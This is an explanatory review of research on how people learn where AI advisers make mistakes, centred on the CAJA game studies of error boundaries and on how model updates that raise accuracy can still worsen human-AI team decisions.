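# Users' Mental Models of Where AI Errs, and the Cost of Model Updates

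## What an AI's error boundary is and how people use it

Many AI systems advise a person, such as a doctor, judge or loan officer, who makes the final decision. Over weeks or months, that person comes to believe that the advice is good on some cases and poor on others, and uses that belief to decide whether to accept each recommendation. Researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction study how people form these beliefs, how accurate the beliefs are, and how replacing the system with a new version affects the decisions people make with it.

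Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, explain the problem with an imaginary doctor. She uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict whether a discharged patient will be readmitted to hospital. The prediction helps her decide whether to enroll the patient in a costly support program that should make that less likely. The classifier is right for 95% of patients, and after a year she has concluded that she can follow its advice on elderly patients. Then the developer releases a new version that is right for 98% of patients but errs on elderly ones. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting its advice on elderly patients even though that advice has become worse.

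A better classifier can lead to worse decisions. In a made-up example, a classifier advises a doctor on 1,000 patients, 300 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor accepts the advice on elderly patients but reviews every younger patient's case herself and corrects the errors, so no final decision is wrong. The new version makes only 20 errors, all on elderly patients. The doctor works as before and accepts all 20, so wrong final decisions rise from zero to 20. She also keeps reviewing the 700 younger patients, although the advice on them is now always right.

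### The decision cycle

Bansal and colleagues call this arrangement AI-advised decision making. The AI recommends an action, and a person accepts or overrides it. The work runs in a cycle of four steps.

1. A case x arrives, such as the record of a patient about to leave hospital.
2. The AI, which may be mistaken, recommends an action h(x).
3. The person makes the decision u, either by accepting the recommendation or by choosing for herself.
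4. A reward r follows. It depends on her action, on the best action (which she could not see when she chose), and on other costs such as the time she spent.

Team performance is the total reward over all cycles or, more simply, the accuracy of the final decisions. The 95% and 98% in the doctor's story are instead the classifier's standalone accuracy, the share of cases it gets right when nobody reviews its answers.

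In the fourth step, the person receives a reward, which she uses to learn when the advice is good. In a hospital, that evidence is ambiguous. If a patient enters the support program and stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the classifier was wrong to predict a readmission or the program prevented one. The cycle also simplifies the third step. A real doctor may let a recommendation partly change her opinion, but the person in the cycle either accepts the advice completely or rejects it.

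### The error boundary and the belief about it

The same research group gave the central definitions in a companion paper. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define the error boundary of a model h as a function that takes a case together with the model's answer and returns whether that answer is correct:

f : (x, h(x)) → {right, wrong}

It is easy to confuse this with the decision boundary, which divides cases by what the model answers. Suppose that the readmission classifier errs on young patients with low blood pressure and on nobody else. Among those patients it may predict readmission for some and no readmission for others, and every one of these predictions is wrong. The error boundary puts all of them on one side, while the decision boundary runs between them. The doctor can read the classifier's answers off her screen, so she meets the decision boundary case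 by case. To see the error boundary she would need the true outcomes, and she does not have them when she decides. It would be worth a great deal to her. With only two possible answers, someone who knew the error boundary exactly would know every correct answer, because she could take the opposite of the model's answer wherever the model errs. (In their experiments the authors write the boundary as a short formula for the wrong side only, such as "young and low blood pressure". On every case outside the formula the AI is right.)

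The person's mental model, in the sense that matters here, is her belief about which cases the AI will get right:

m : x′ → {trust, do not trust}

The mark on x′ indicates that the person and the machine may have different information about a case. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may have recent test results and trends that she has not looked at. Two patients who look identical to her can therefore differ for the classifier, and if it fails on one of them, she will see no reason for the failure. This simple m also leaves out the AI's answer, so it cannot represent a doctor's observation that the classifier is reliable when it predicts a readmission and unreliable when it predicts none. Bansal and colleagues allow for richer versions that include the answer and the AI's stated confidence, and that return a probability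 instead of a yes or no.

Wherever m and f disagree, the person makes one of two mistakes. She may accept a wrong answer and act on it, so that a patient who needed the support program goes home without it. Or she may override a right answer, which wastes her time and also lowers accuracy if her own answer is wrong. After the update, the imaginary doctor accepts wrong answers for 20 elderly patients and spends time needlessly on 700 younger ones.

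Knowing an AI's error boundary is different from general trust, which is how much a person relies on the system overall. A doctor may correctly put the old classifier's accuracy at 95% and still have no idea which patients to review. Knowing the boundary is also different from understanding how the system works. Bansal and colleagues separate "How does the system work?" from "When does the system err?", and a person can answer either question without the other. The imaginary doctor may know nothing about how to train a classifier and still know that she can rely on the old one for elderly patients. An engineer could explain the training procedure without having noticed that the new version fails on those patients. Bansal and colleagues also note that some explanations of AI predictions describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail.

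### Where the idea of a mental model comes from

The term "mental model" is older than its use for AI. AURA Lab's *Mental Models*, a short history of the concept, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and runs it to anticipate events. Four decades later, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied the idea to machines in *Some Observations on Mental Models*. He argued that people form a model of a device by using it and keep modifying the model until it gives workable results. The model need not be technically accurate, and usually is not. Its purpose is to let the person anticipate what the device will do.

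Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators and found their mental models incomplete, unstable and full of superstition. They pressed the clear button several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. He thought this quite sensible, because one crude rule that works on every calculator requires a few extra key presses but saves the user from remembering the details of each. "Review every younger patient" is a similar rule, since the doctor does some unnecessary work but has little to remember.

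Such rules are simplified models, and Norman (2013) writes in *The Design of Everyday Things* that simplified models are valuable only as long as their assumptions hold. He gives the example of files in the cloud. A user who thinks her documents are stored on her own device has no trouble until the network connection drops. Then she can still see the text on her screen but cannot save it, and nothing in her model explains why. The doctor's rule likewise depended on the classifier staying the same.

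Early research on users' mental models of AI mostly studied whether people understood how a system worked. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people spend five days using an internet radio service whose song recommendations they could correct. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on using the service, and half had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it used word statistics to judge whether two artists were similar. The researchers then asked which adjustment would achieve the goal in each of six scenarios, such as wanting more music like the Beatles. The group with the longer lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days. The others learned little from use alone. Their scores did not change significantly over the five days, although their confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

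That is good evidence that a short lesson can teach people how a recommender works, but it doesn't show whether people can learn where an AI errs. As Kulesza and colleagues note, only the listener can judge whether a song was a good choice, so the service had no error boundary to learn.

### The CAJA game

To study beliefs about an AI's errors, experimenters need a task with right answers, an AI whose mistakes they can control, and a way to keep participants' own skill from affecting the results. Real workplaces offer little of this. Bansal and colleagues point out that studying practicing experts would give them less control over the AI and might largely measure differences in the experts' experience. They built a web game called CAJA instead, and the founding experiments on error boundaries and updates all used it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), the team's account for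 general readers, describes the platform as openly available and still at an early stage.

The player works on an assembly line and must decide whether each box-like object that comes past is defective. She can see some of the object's features, such as its shape, color and size, but not its contents. An AI called Marvin, which has access to all the features, recommends a label. She can accept it or press a "compute" button that always returns the correct label. She then sees her reward, and the next object arrives.

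The game draws the true labels at random. Nothing about a small blue square makes it more or less likely to be defective, so nobody can get better at spotting defects, however long she plays. Marvin's mistakes do follow a pattern. In one version Marvin errs on every small circle and on nothing else, and a player who works this out knows when to press the button. The experimenters can change the pattern, its complexity, the number of visible features, Marvin's accuracy and the payoffs, and they can change them partway through a game. In the studies the payoffs were these:

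| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Player accepts | gains 4 cents | loses 16 cents |
| Player computes | 0 | 0 |

The compute button represents a person doing the job herself. She does it perfectly, but it takes time, represented here by the 4 cents she gives up by not accepting a correct answer. The 16-cent loss simulates high-stakes work, where a wrong decision loses much more than a right one gains.

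The experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* used 25 workers per condition, hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid an average of about $20 an hour. To remove spam, the team dropped the bottom quarter of workers by performance. This removed people who clicked at random, but very likely also some who tried and failed to find the pattern, so the published averages may overstate how well the typical player did. Those averages show players getting closer to the best possible choices over the rounds.

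### When accepting pays

The payoffs fix how reliable Marvin has to be before a player should accept. Let p be the probability that Marvin is right about the object in front of her. Accepting then brings, on average,

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents,

and computing brings nothing. Accepting is the better choice only if 20p is more than 16, that is, if p is above 80%. On a kind of object that Marvin gets right 85% of the time, each acceptance earns 1 cent on average. At 75% it loses 1 cent.

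The right choice depends on Marvin's reliability on that kind of object, not over the whole game. In the study of updates, Marvin began with an overall accuracy of exactly 80%. At that accuracy, a player who accepts all of Marvin's answers earns nothing per hundred, gaining 320 cents on the 80 correct ones and losing 320 on the 20 wrong ones. A player who computes every answer also earns nothing. One who knows the error boundary exactly accepts the 80 correct answers, computes the other 20 and earns 320 cents.

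A player who knows only part of the boundary earns something in between. If she misses ten of Marvin's 20 errors, she ends with 160 cents. If she catches all 20 but also computes ten objects that Marvin had right, she ends with 280. Accepting a wrong answer costs four times as much as overriding a right one. So a player who is unsure where the boundary runs should distrust Marvin on too many objects rather than too few, much as Norman's calculator users pressed clear more often than they needed to.

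The threshold depends on the stakes. If accepting a right answer gains G and accepting a wrong one loses L, both measured against doing the job oneself, accepting is worthwhile when p is above L/(G + L). In the made-up numbers, the old classifier was right on 650 of the imaginary doctor's 700 younger patients, or about 93%, so at CAJA's stakes she should have accepted its advice on them as well. Reviewing every one makes sense only if L is more than 13 times G, which may well be true in medicine. "Trust" in the mental model therefore combines a belief about the AI with a judgment about how bad its errors are, and two doctors who agree completely on where the classifier fails can still disagree about which patients to review.

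The doctor also has no compute button, and her own review is sometimes wrong, so she should demand less reliability from the classifier than she would if her review were always right. If its advice on a group of patients is right 90% of the time and her own judgment on the same group is right 85% of the time, replacing its answers with hers makes the decisions worse on average, even if the review takes her no time or effort.

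## How much accurate beliefs about AI errors are worth to the team

When Marvin is 80% accurate, knowing his error boundary exactly is worth 320 cents per 100 objects to a CAJA player. One formula gives the value of any less accurate belief. Let a be the share of Marvin's right answers that the player accepts, and b the share of his wrong answers that she accepts. Out of 100 objects Marvin gets 80 right and 20 wrong, so she earns

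4 × 80a − 16 × 20b = 320(a − b) cents.

Only the gap between the two shares matters. A player who simply becomes more trusting raises a and b together and gains nothing.

Suppose that Marvin errs on small circles, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. Large circles make up another 20, and half the objects of every kind are blue. Players with different beliefs then earn these amounts:

| The player thinks Marvin errs on | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
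|---|---|---|---|
| small circles | 80 | 0 | 320 cents |
| all circles | 60 | 0 | 240 cents |
| small blue circles | 80 | 10 | 160 cents |
| blue objects | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| large circles | 60 | 20 | −80 cents |

A player whose rule is too broad or too narrow still earns much of the full amount. A player who expects errors on blue objects does no better than one who tosses a coin, since Marvin errs on blue objects exactly as often as on the rest. A player who expects errors on large circles loses money and would do better with no theory.

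The value of knowing the error boundary also depends on how accurate the AI is. It is the amount a player would earn beyond the better of two blanket policies, accepting every answer or accepting none. If Marvin were right 95% of the time, a player who accepted everything would earn 300 cents per 100 cases and one who knew the boundary would earn 380, so the knowledge would be worth 80 cents. At 60% accuracy it would be worth 240. At CAJA's payoffs the value peaks at exactly 80% accuracy, so that is where an experiment leaves the most room for mental models to affect earnings. A larger penalty for accepting wrong answers moves the peak to a higher accuracy. If the penalty were 400 cents instead of 16, knowing the error boundary of an AI that is right 99% of the time would be worth 396 cents per 100 cases.

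### Evidence from games

The formula gives the value of a belief to someone who acts on it consistently, and real players may not. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked players to describe when Marvin made mistakes, labeled each description correct, partially correct, unsure or wrong, and compared the labels with the players' scores. Players who gave more accurate descriptions tended to score higher.

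This matches the arithmetic, but we can't conclude from a correlation that the beliefs produced the scores. An attentive player is more likely to find the pattern, and also less likely to press the wrong button or forget what she saw two rounds ago. The label doesn't record when a player found the pattern, so someone who worked it out near the end could have a correct account and a poor score. Some players may also avoid Marvin's errors without being able to put the rule into words. A better test would be to change what people know about an AI's errors and measure whether their results change.

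*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US defense research agency DARPA, came closer to that. It paired people with an AI in a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Two groups of marines defend a base against waves of enemies, and the player can command both groups or hand one to the AI. The researchers planted failures that made the AI do badly in about a third of the waves. For example, whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the AI's marines stopped attacking and just walked toward the enemy.

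Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after a training session. In the session, they replayed the AI's actions on an interface that showed which features of the situation had led to each one, such as the marines' health or the number of enemies in the top half of the map. They read the explanations aloud and saw contrasting examples of the AI playing well and badly. Afterwards, they better understood when the AI would fail, made better choices about when to use it, and scored higher. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations, which suggests that practice alone doesn't account for the gains.

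Some participants did more than choose when to use the AI. Once they understood the rule about the bottom left quarter, they moved their own units to draw the enemy out of it, and the AI kept fighting. Players in CAJA can't do this because they cannot change the object in front of them. When people have some control over which cases an AI receives, the payoff formula understates the value of knowing where the AI fails.

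The study also shows how much a crude belief can hurt the team. The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft 2, whose built-in AI rarely fails so oddly. After a few failures, several decided that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it at all, which meant giving up its help in the two-thirds of waves where it did well. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way.

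Druce and colleagues do not say how many people took part, and they leave the full results to another publication. Charles River Analytics, which carried out the project, also reports that participants came to follow the AI where it performed well, but this is the same team describing its own explanations. The training combined several elements, so the contrasting examples may have contributed as much to the gain as the interface did.

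*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) studied a third game, in which the AI's errors occurred naturally. An AI called WordBot gives one-word hints, and a person guesses the target word. The researchers first listened to 11 people think aloud as they played. Then 89 online workers played five or ten rounds, with up to five guesses in each, and answered a survey on how they thought WordBot behaved. The researchers split these workers into two groups at the median number of wins.

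The more successful half had more accurate beliefs on some points. They were less inclined to think that WordBot adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses, which it rarely does (a mean rating of 3.9 against 4.6), or that it remembered earlier rounds, which it does not do (3.6 against 4.4). They also gave lower ratings to the claim that it often hints with antonyms; it uses them 11% of the time. Playing ten rounds instead of five made no significant difference to participants' answers, and neither coding experience nor familiarity with machine learning predicted who won.

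This is weaker evidence than it appears that knowing an error boundary is valuable. WordBot is weak on certain subjects (35% of its hints about places are bad, compared with 11% of its hints about food), but winners and losers did not differ significantly on the questions about subjects. The losers also gave higher average ratings on all seven questions, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to credit WordBot with abilities. As in CAJA, the direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who had just lost several rounds had seen WordBot behave differently than people who had won them.

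### Knowing how a system works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) found signs, contrary to their expectations, that people who understand how a system works catch fewer of its mistakes. They gave 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants up to 20 minutes each to write a cover letter with one. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model produces a batch of suggestions and the platform filters them before showing any. When asked whether the platform filtered suggestions, 79% of those who saw the longer video answered correctly, compared with 21% of the others.

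Whenever a writer asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. Of the suggestions people accepted, 22.6% were faulty in the group that watched the longer video, compared with 14.6% in the group that watched the shorter one. The better-informed group's finished letters also needed more corrections per word.

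These differences are fragile. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions is not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The number of faulty suggestions accepted per word of the letter does differ significantly (p = 0.015), but not when the analysis includes native language (p = 0.073), and the group with the shorter video happened to contain more native English speakers. An eight-person pilot found the opposite pattern, with 22% faulty for the shorter video and 11% for the longer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that understanding a system makes people careless, though it does give a reason to doubt that understanding makes them careful.

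Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and so led people to rely on it too much. The platform also chose at random which suggestions to make faulty, so no information about language models or filters could have helped anyone predict the mistakes. The only way to find them was to read each suggestion closely. Both groups evidently did some of that, because people who picked blindly would have accepted faulty suggestions about 40% of the time.

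In the StarCraft study, by contrast, the failures followed rules, and the explanations pointed participants to conditions they could see on the screen. This seems to be the difference that matters, because an explanation of how a system works helps when the user can deduce from it where the system will fail. Rismani and colleagues cite an example from driving: people who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it behaves unsafely than people who know only how to operate it. With machine learning, the deduction often fails. WordBot had access to a database that linked Paris to France, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, yet its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A player who knew about the database would have expected better hints. Gero and colleagues therefore argue that an accurate picture of such a system has to come partly from studying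 its behavior.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations of where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance on it more than general explanations of its reasoning.

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy is not enough either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. After seeing its answers, participants were right on only 49.8% of the questions, and on 48.8% after reading its explanations as well. If the AI performed as it had before, they would have done far better by accepting all its answers. The study was small (its statistics imply about 27 participants). One possible reason for the result is that the more confident participants were in their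 own first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

An accurate belief about the AI is therefore worth little to a person who misjudges her own competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Such a person could know exactly which cases are hard for the AI and still override it on the easy ones. This problem doesn't appear in CAJA, because its compute button is never wrong.

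### When checking is cheap

A user who can verify any answer in a moment doesn't need a mental model of where the AI errs. If a correct decision in CAJA is worth 4 cents, and a check costs k cents and always gives the right label, a player who checks all 100 objects earns 100(4 − k) cents. A player who knows the error boundary checks only the 20 objects that Marvin gets wrong and earns 400 − 20k cents. The difference is 80k cents, the cost of the 80 checks she skips. That is 320 cents in the actual game, where k is 4, but it would be 80 cents if a check cost 1 cent and nothing if checks were free.

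Many uses of AI produce output that is easy to check, such as the spelling in a cover letter. Most of the writers in Rismani and colleagues' study noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, but some still accepted faulty ones, and a few said they fixed the mistakes afterwards. Even when checking is easy, only people who actually check can do without a mental model of the AI's errors. Checking is much harder for the imaginary doctor, who cannot look up whether a patient will return to hospital and would have to assess the patient again herself.

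### When the AI shows its confidence

A more serious objection is that the AI could do this work for the user. Many systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. If the scores are well calibrated, 90% of the answers shown with 90% confidence are right. A CAJA player with such scores could accept every answer above 80% and compute the rest herself, without thinking about where Marvin fails.

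This is correct in principle, but calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. An AI that is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" on every object is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are worth nothing to the player. If it instead shows 95% on half the objects and 65% on the other half, and both figures are accurate, she accepts only the first half and earns 150 cents per 100 objects. That is less than half of what she would earn with full knowledge of the boundary. To replace that knowledge completely, the scores would have to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

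People also have to use the scores well. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study of medical diagnosis in which AI advice led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores. In the paper's own experiment, however, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the quality of the explanation changed how much the confidence mattered. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the AI's real reliability but was not enough to improve the decisions people and the AI made together. The paper itself reports better decisions after a layer was added to a calibrated model, based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks and distort probabilities.

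*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people can read such confidence scores. Its 200 participants watched colored dots move on a screen for one second, saw an AI's verdict on which color had the most dots, and judged whether the verdict was right. The colors in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after every trial whether it had been right.

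In the standard condition, right answers mostly came with confidence scores above 50% and wrong ones with scores below. Anyone who used 50% as the cutoff would have judged about 97% of the answers correctly from the start. Participants judged 62% correctly over the first ten trials and 86% over the last ten. They learned just as well when the AI was overconfident (from 55% to 87%) or underconfident (from 62% to 88%). When Li and Steyvers reversed the scores, so that high confidence signaled a wrong answer, 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

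People can therefore learn what a score means, even a distorted one, within 50 trials. But they do have to learn it, and what they learn is a belief about when the AI is right. The objection replaces a mental model of kinds of cases with one of confidence levels, which is probably easier to learn because users have only one number to watch. Li and Steyvers also gave participants immediate, unambiguous feedback on every trial, which few workplaces can offer.

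A confidence score also can't reflect information that the AI lacks. If the imaginary doctor knows that a patient skips his medication but his record omits this, the classifier may show 95% confidence for him, as it does for similar patients who take theirs. That figure can be wrong for him even if it is right for the group, and the doctor will override it only if she has learned that the classifier fails on patients like him.

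## Which patterns of error people can learn

The imaginary doctor can learn that her classifier fails on patients who skip their medication, but only if the failures form a pattern she can notice. Some patterns are easier to notice than others, even when the AI makes the same number of mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used the CAJA game to study three factors that might explain why. Parsimony is how simply one can describe the error boundary. Stochasticity is how far the errors depart from that description. Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case to the user.

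### Parsimony

To measure parsimony, the researchers wrote each error boundary as one or more conjunctions joined by "or". A conjunction is a set of conditions that must all hold, and each condition is called a literal. "Small and circle" is one conjunction with two literals. "(Red and square) or (small and circle)" has two conjunctions with two literals each. So does the boundary of a classifier that errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. Real error boundaries can take any form, but this notation let the researchers make a boundary more complex one step at a time.

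They then compared players whose Marvin followed a rule with one conjunction to those whose Marvin followed a rule with two. Some features catch the eye more than others, so they randomly assigned players different versions of the same formula. For example, Marvin might err on red squares for one player and on blue circles for another. Each condition started with 25 workers, and dropping the bottom quarter left about 19 on average.

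Players scored higher when the rule for Marvin's errors had one conjunction than when it had two. Bansal and colleagues show this in a graph without a significance test, and with so few players the size of the difference is uncertain. The direction makes sense, though, because a player who has found one of two conjunctions must notice that some errors still don't fit and search for the other. If Marvin is 80% accurate and the errors divide equally between two conjunctions, a player who finds only one earns 160 of the possible 320 cents. Dropping the weakest players probably made the two-conjunction rule look easier to learn than it is, because more of the players dropped there had likely tried to learn it and failed.

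The number of conditions in a rule doesn't measure how easy each one is to see. Druce and colleagues planted a rule in their StarCraft AI about the bottom left quarter and an odd number of marines, which by this count is as simple as "small and circle". But a player can see at a glance that an object is small, while she has to count her marines to know whether their number is odd. CAJA's random versions average out such differences, so its results concern the form of a rule, and a developer can't use them to predict which features users will notice.

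### Task dimensionality

A player who sees more features has more possible rules to consider. If every feature has two values, such as red or blue, and a rule specifies the values of two features, there are 12 possible rules for objects with three features, 40 with five and 180 with ten. Bansal and colleagues found that scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. A new feature may make the AI more accurate but its errors harder to learn, which gives developers a reason to hesitate before adding one.

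The same experiment complicates the advice to keep error boundaries simple. With one conjunction and a fixed number of features, players scored higher when the rule had more literals ("small red circles" rather than "small objects"), even though the paper defines longer rules as less parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors become more specific with more literals.

One way to understand this is to count the kinds of object on which Marvin errs. Three two-valued features give eight possible kinds, and five give 32.

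| Marvin errs on | Conjunctions | Literals in each | Kinds affected, of 8 | Kinds affected, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small objects | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| small circles | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| small red circles | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| red squares or small circles | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose Marvin makes 20 errors per 100 objects under every rule, and the objects have three features. If Marvin errs only on small red circles, a player sees it fail on that one kind of object 20 times. If it errs on all small objects, she sees it fail on four kinds about five times each. A player who simply remembers which objects Marvin got wrong has to remember one kind in the first game and four in the second. Adding a literal reduces the number of kinds to remember, while adding a visible feature or a second conjunction increases it, so this count fits all three results.

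This suggests that many players remember particular kinds of object before they find a rule. One player whose choices the researchers plotted did so. If players went straight to the shortest rule, "small objects" should have been the easiest. But the count can't be the whole explanation, because it makes "small objects" as hard as "red squares or small circles", which seems unlikely for anyone who has noticed that size matters.

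The explanation also assumes that Marvin's accuracy stayed the same as the rule grew longer. If all eight kinds of object came up equally often, Marvin would err on half of them under a one-literal rule but only an eighth under a three-literal rule. Even a perfect player's earnings would then rise from 200 to 350 cents per 100 objects, so higher scores would be weak evidence of learning. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with exactly the same accuracy can lead to different team performance, which suggests that they held Marvin's accuracy fixed.

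### Stochasticity

An error boundary is non-stochastic if it separates all the AI's mistakes from all its right answers. A classifier that errs on every young patient with low blood pressure, and on nobody else, has a non-stochastic boundary. If the classifier gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is somewhat stochastic, and a doctor who knows this error pattern will sometimes override a correct answer.

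Bansal and colleagues varied how likely Marvin was to err on objects inside and outside the region that the formula describes. In three conditions the errors were one-sided, meaning that they occurred only inside the region, with a probability of 1, 0.85 or 0.7. In the fourth condition the errors were two-sided, meaning that they could occur anywhere, with a probability of 0.85 inside the region and 0.15 outside it.

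The share of workers who made the best choice rose to about 100% during the game when errors were one-sided, but stayed close to 50% when they were two-sided.

One reason is that two-sided errors are much weaker clues than one-sided errors. Suppose that objects have three features and a player knows that the rule is a conjunction of two literals, so 12 rules are possible. If the errors are one-sided, an error on a small red circle leaves three: "small and red", "small and circle", and "red and circle". A second error, on a small blue circle, leaves only "small and circle".

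With two-sided errors, no single observation excludes any rule, because Marvin sometimes errs outside the region too. If the region were small circles, and these made up a quarter of all objects, about 35% of his errors would fall outside it. A player could still find the rule by keeping a written tally, since Marvin's error rate is almost six times as high inside the region as outside it. A player who relies on memory has to compare error rates for eight kinds of object while the game continues, and a few striking errors outside the region can easily mislead her.

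### Low earnings and failure to learn

Two-sided errors also reduce what a player can earn after she has learned the rule. Accepting Marvin's answer pays only when he is right more than 80% of the time, so the four conditions look like this:

| Chance of error outside, inside | Average value of accepting outside | Average value of accepting inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0, 0.85 | 4 cents | −13 cents |
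| 0, 0.7 | 4 cents | −10 cents |
| 0.15, 0.85 | 1 cent | −13 cents |

The best policy in every row is to accept outside the region and compute inside it. A player who follows this policy perfectly earns 4 cents per accepted object when errors are one-sided, but only 1 cent when they are two-sided. Low scores in the two-sided condition are therefore partly unavoidable, however good the player's mental model is.

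The share of good choices is a better measure of learning. A player who knew the rule would choose the better action every time. If the experimenters instead scored each choice by whether Marvin was right about that object, she would still be correct 85% of the time. The actual players were correct about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

This is good evidence that players did not use the pattern, but weaker evidence that they couldn't find it. Outside the region, Marvin is right 85% of the time, barely above the break-even rate. A player who accepts his answers there loses 16 cents about once in every seven objects, and each loss cancels four gains. If she presses the compute button for all of these objects instead, she gives up an average of only 1 cent per object. Some players may have suspected the rule and decided that it wasn't worth following. A smaller penalty would help separate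 the two explanations. If accepting a wrong answer lost 4 cents instead of 16, accepting outside the region would earn an average of 2.8 cents per object, giving players a clearer reason to use what they knew.

Bansal and colleagues also report that greater stochasticity made it hard to trust Marvin even when errors were one-sided. They point to rounds in the (0, 0.7) condition in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players accepted the answer. At least some of those refusals may have been good decisions, because Marvin is right about only around 30% of the objects inside the region in that condition, and a player who knows the rule should still compute all of them.

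### Where irregular errors come from

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real AI's errors may not follow a clean rule. One is that developers often prefer a simpler model that gets some training cases wrong to a complicated one that fits every case, because the simpler model tends to generalize better to new cases. Its training errors lie near its decision boundary, where the model changes from one answer to the other, and users may see nothing these cases have in common.

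Errors can also be harder to predict when the AI and the person see different features. Suppose that Marvin errs on all small red circles but the game doesn't show color. If half the small circles are red, a player finds that Marvin fails on half the small circles for no apparent reason. The best she can do is compute them all, which gives up 4 cents on each blue one, and practice won't improve on that. Showing the color would give her a clean rule but also one more feature to watch, and the experiments on dimensionality favor showing fewer. Bansal and colleagues recommend removing features that are irrelevant to both the machine and the person. For the rest, they recommend weighing the accuracy the AI gains from each feature against the accuracy users' mental models lose.

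The remaining source of error is randomness in the outcome, or causes that the model cannot capture. Of two patients with identical records who go home on the same day, only one may return to hospital. If 15% of outcomes in every group of patients are unpredictable, even the best possible classifier will misclassify 15% of patients in each. Those errors are two-sided, and neither a better model nor a better screen can remove them. Medical prediction may therefore be closer to the one CAJA condition in which players failed to improve than to the conditions in which they succeeded.

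Parsimony and low stochasticity can also conflict, since simplifying an error boundary may make it less clean. Suppose that red squares and small circles each make up 10 of every 100 objects, and that two versions of Marvin are both 80% accurate. Version A errs on all red squares and all small circles. Version B errs on all small circles and on ten of the other 90 objects at random. B's rule is shorter, but a player who knows it perfectly still accepts ten wrong answers and earns 160 cents. A player who knows A's rule perfectly earns 320 cents, and one who has found only the small circles earns 160. At equal accuracy, a second cluster of errors is therefore better than scattered errors, because the user might find it.

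### Tests with realistic tasks

CAJA removes everything except the error pattern, so it cannot show whether people notice patterns while also doing a difficult job. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of blood vessels and decided whether any vessel had stalled. An AI assistant advised them. For one group, it had a high true positive rate, meaning it was good at recognizing stalled vessels. For another, it had a high true negative rate, meaning it was good at recognizing flowing ones. For a third, it was balanced between the two.

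Afterwards, 72% of users said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors the assistant made. Of the 33 users whose assistant made more errors on one kind of vessel, only nine correctly identified that kind. Three chose the wrong kind, and 21 thought the errors were equal.

An assistant that errs mostly on flowing vessels does so by calling them stalled, so a user could have followed a rule with one condition and been more careful when it said "stalled". But the pattern was only a tendency, with errors on both kinds of vessel, as in CAJA's two-sided condition. The result fits the finding that people struggle with such errors, although the groups were small and some users may have sensed a pattern they couldn't report.

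*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to current office work. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. The researchers showed the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, ascending or descending, to make the pattern easier to notice.

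Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and those who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw failures on easy diagrams, who bid an average of 23 cents, and people who saw failures on hard ones, who bid 25 (p = 0.161).

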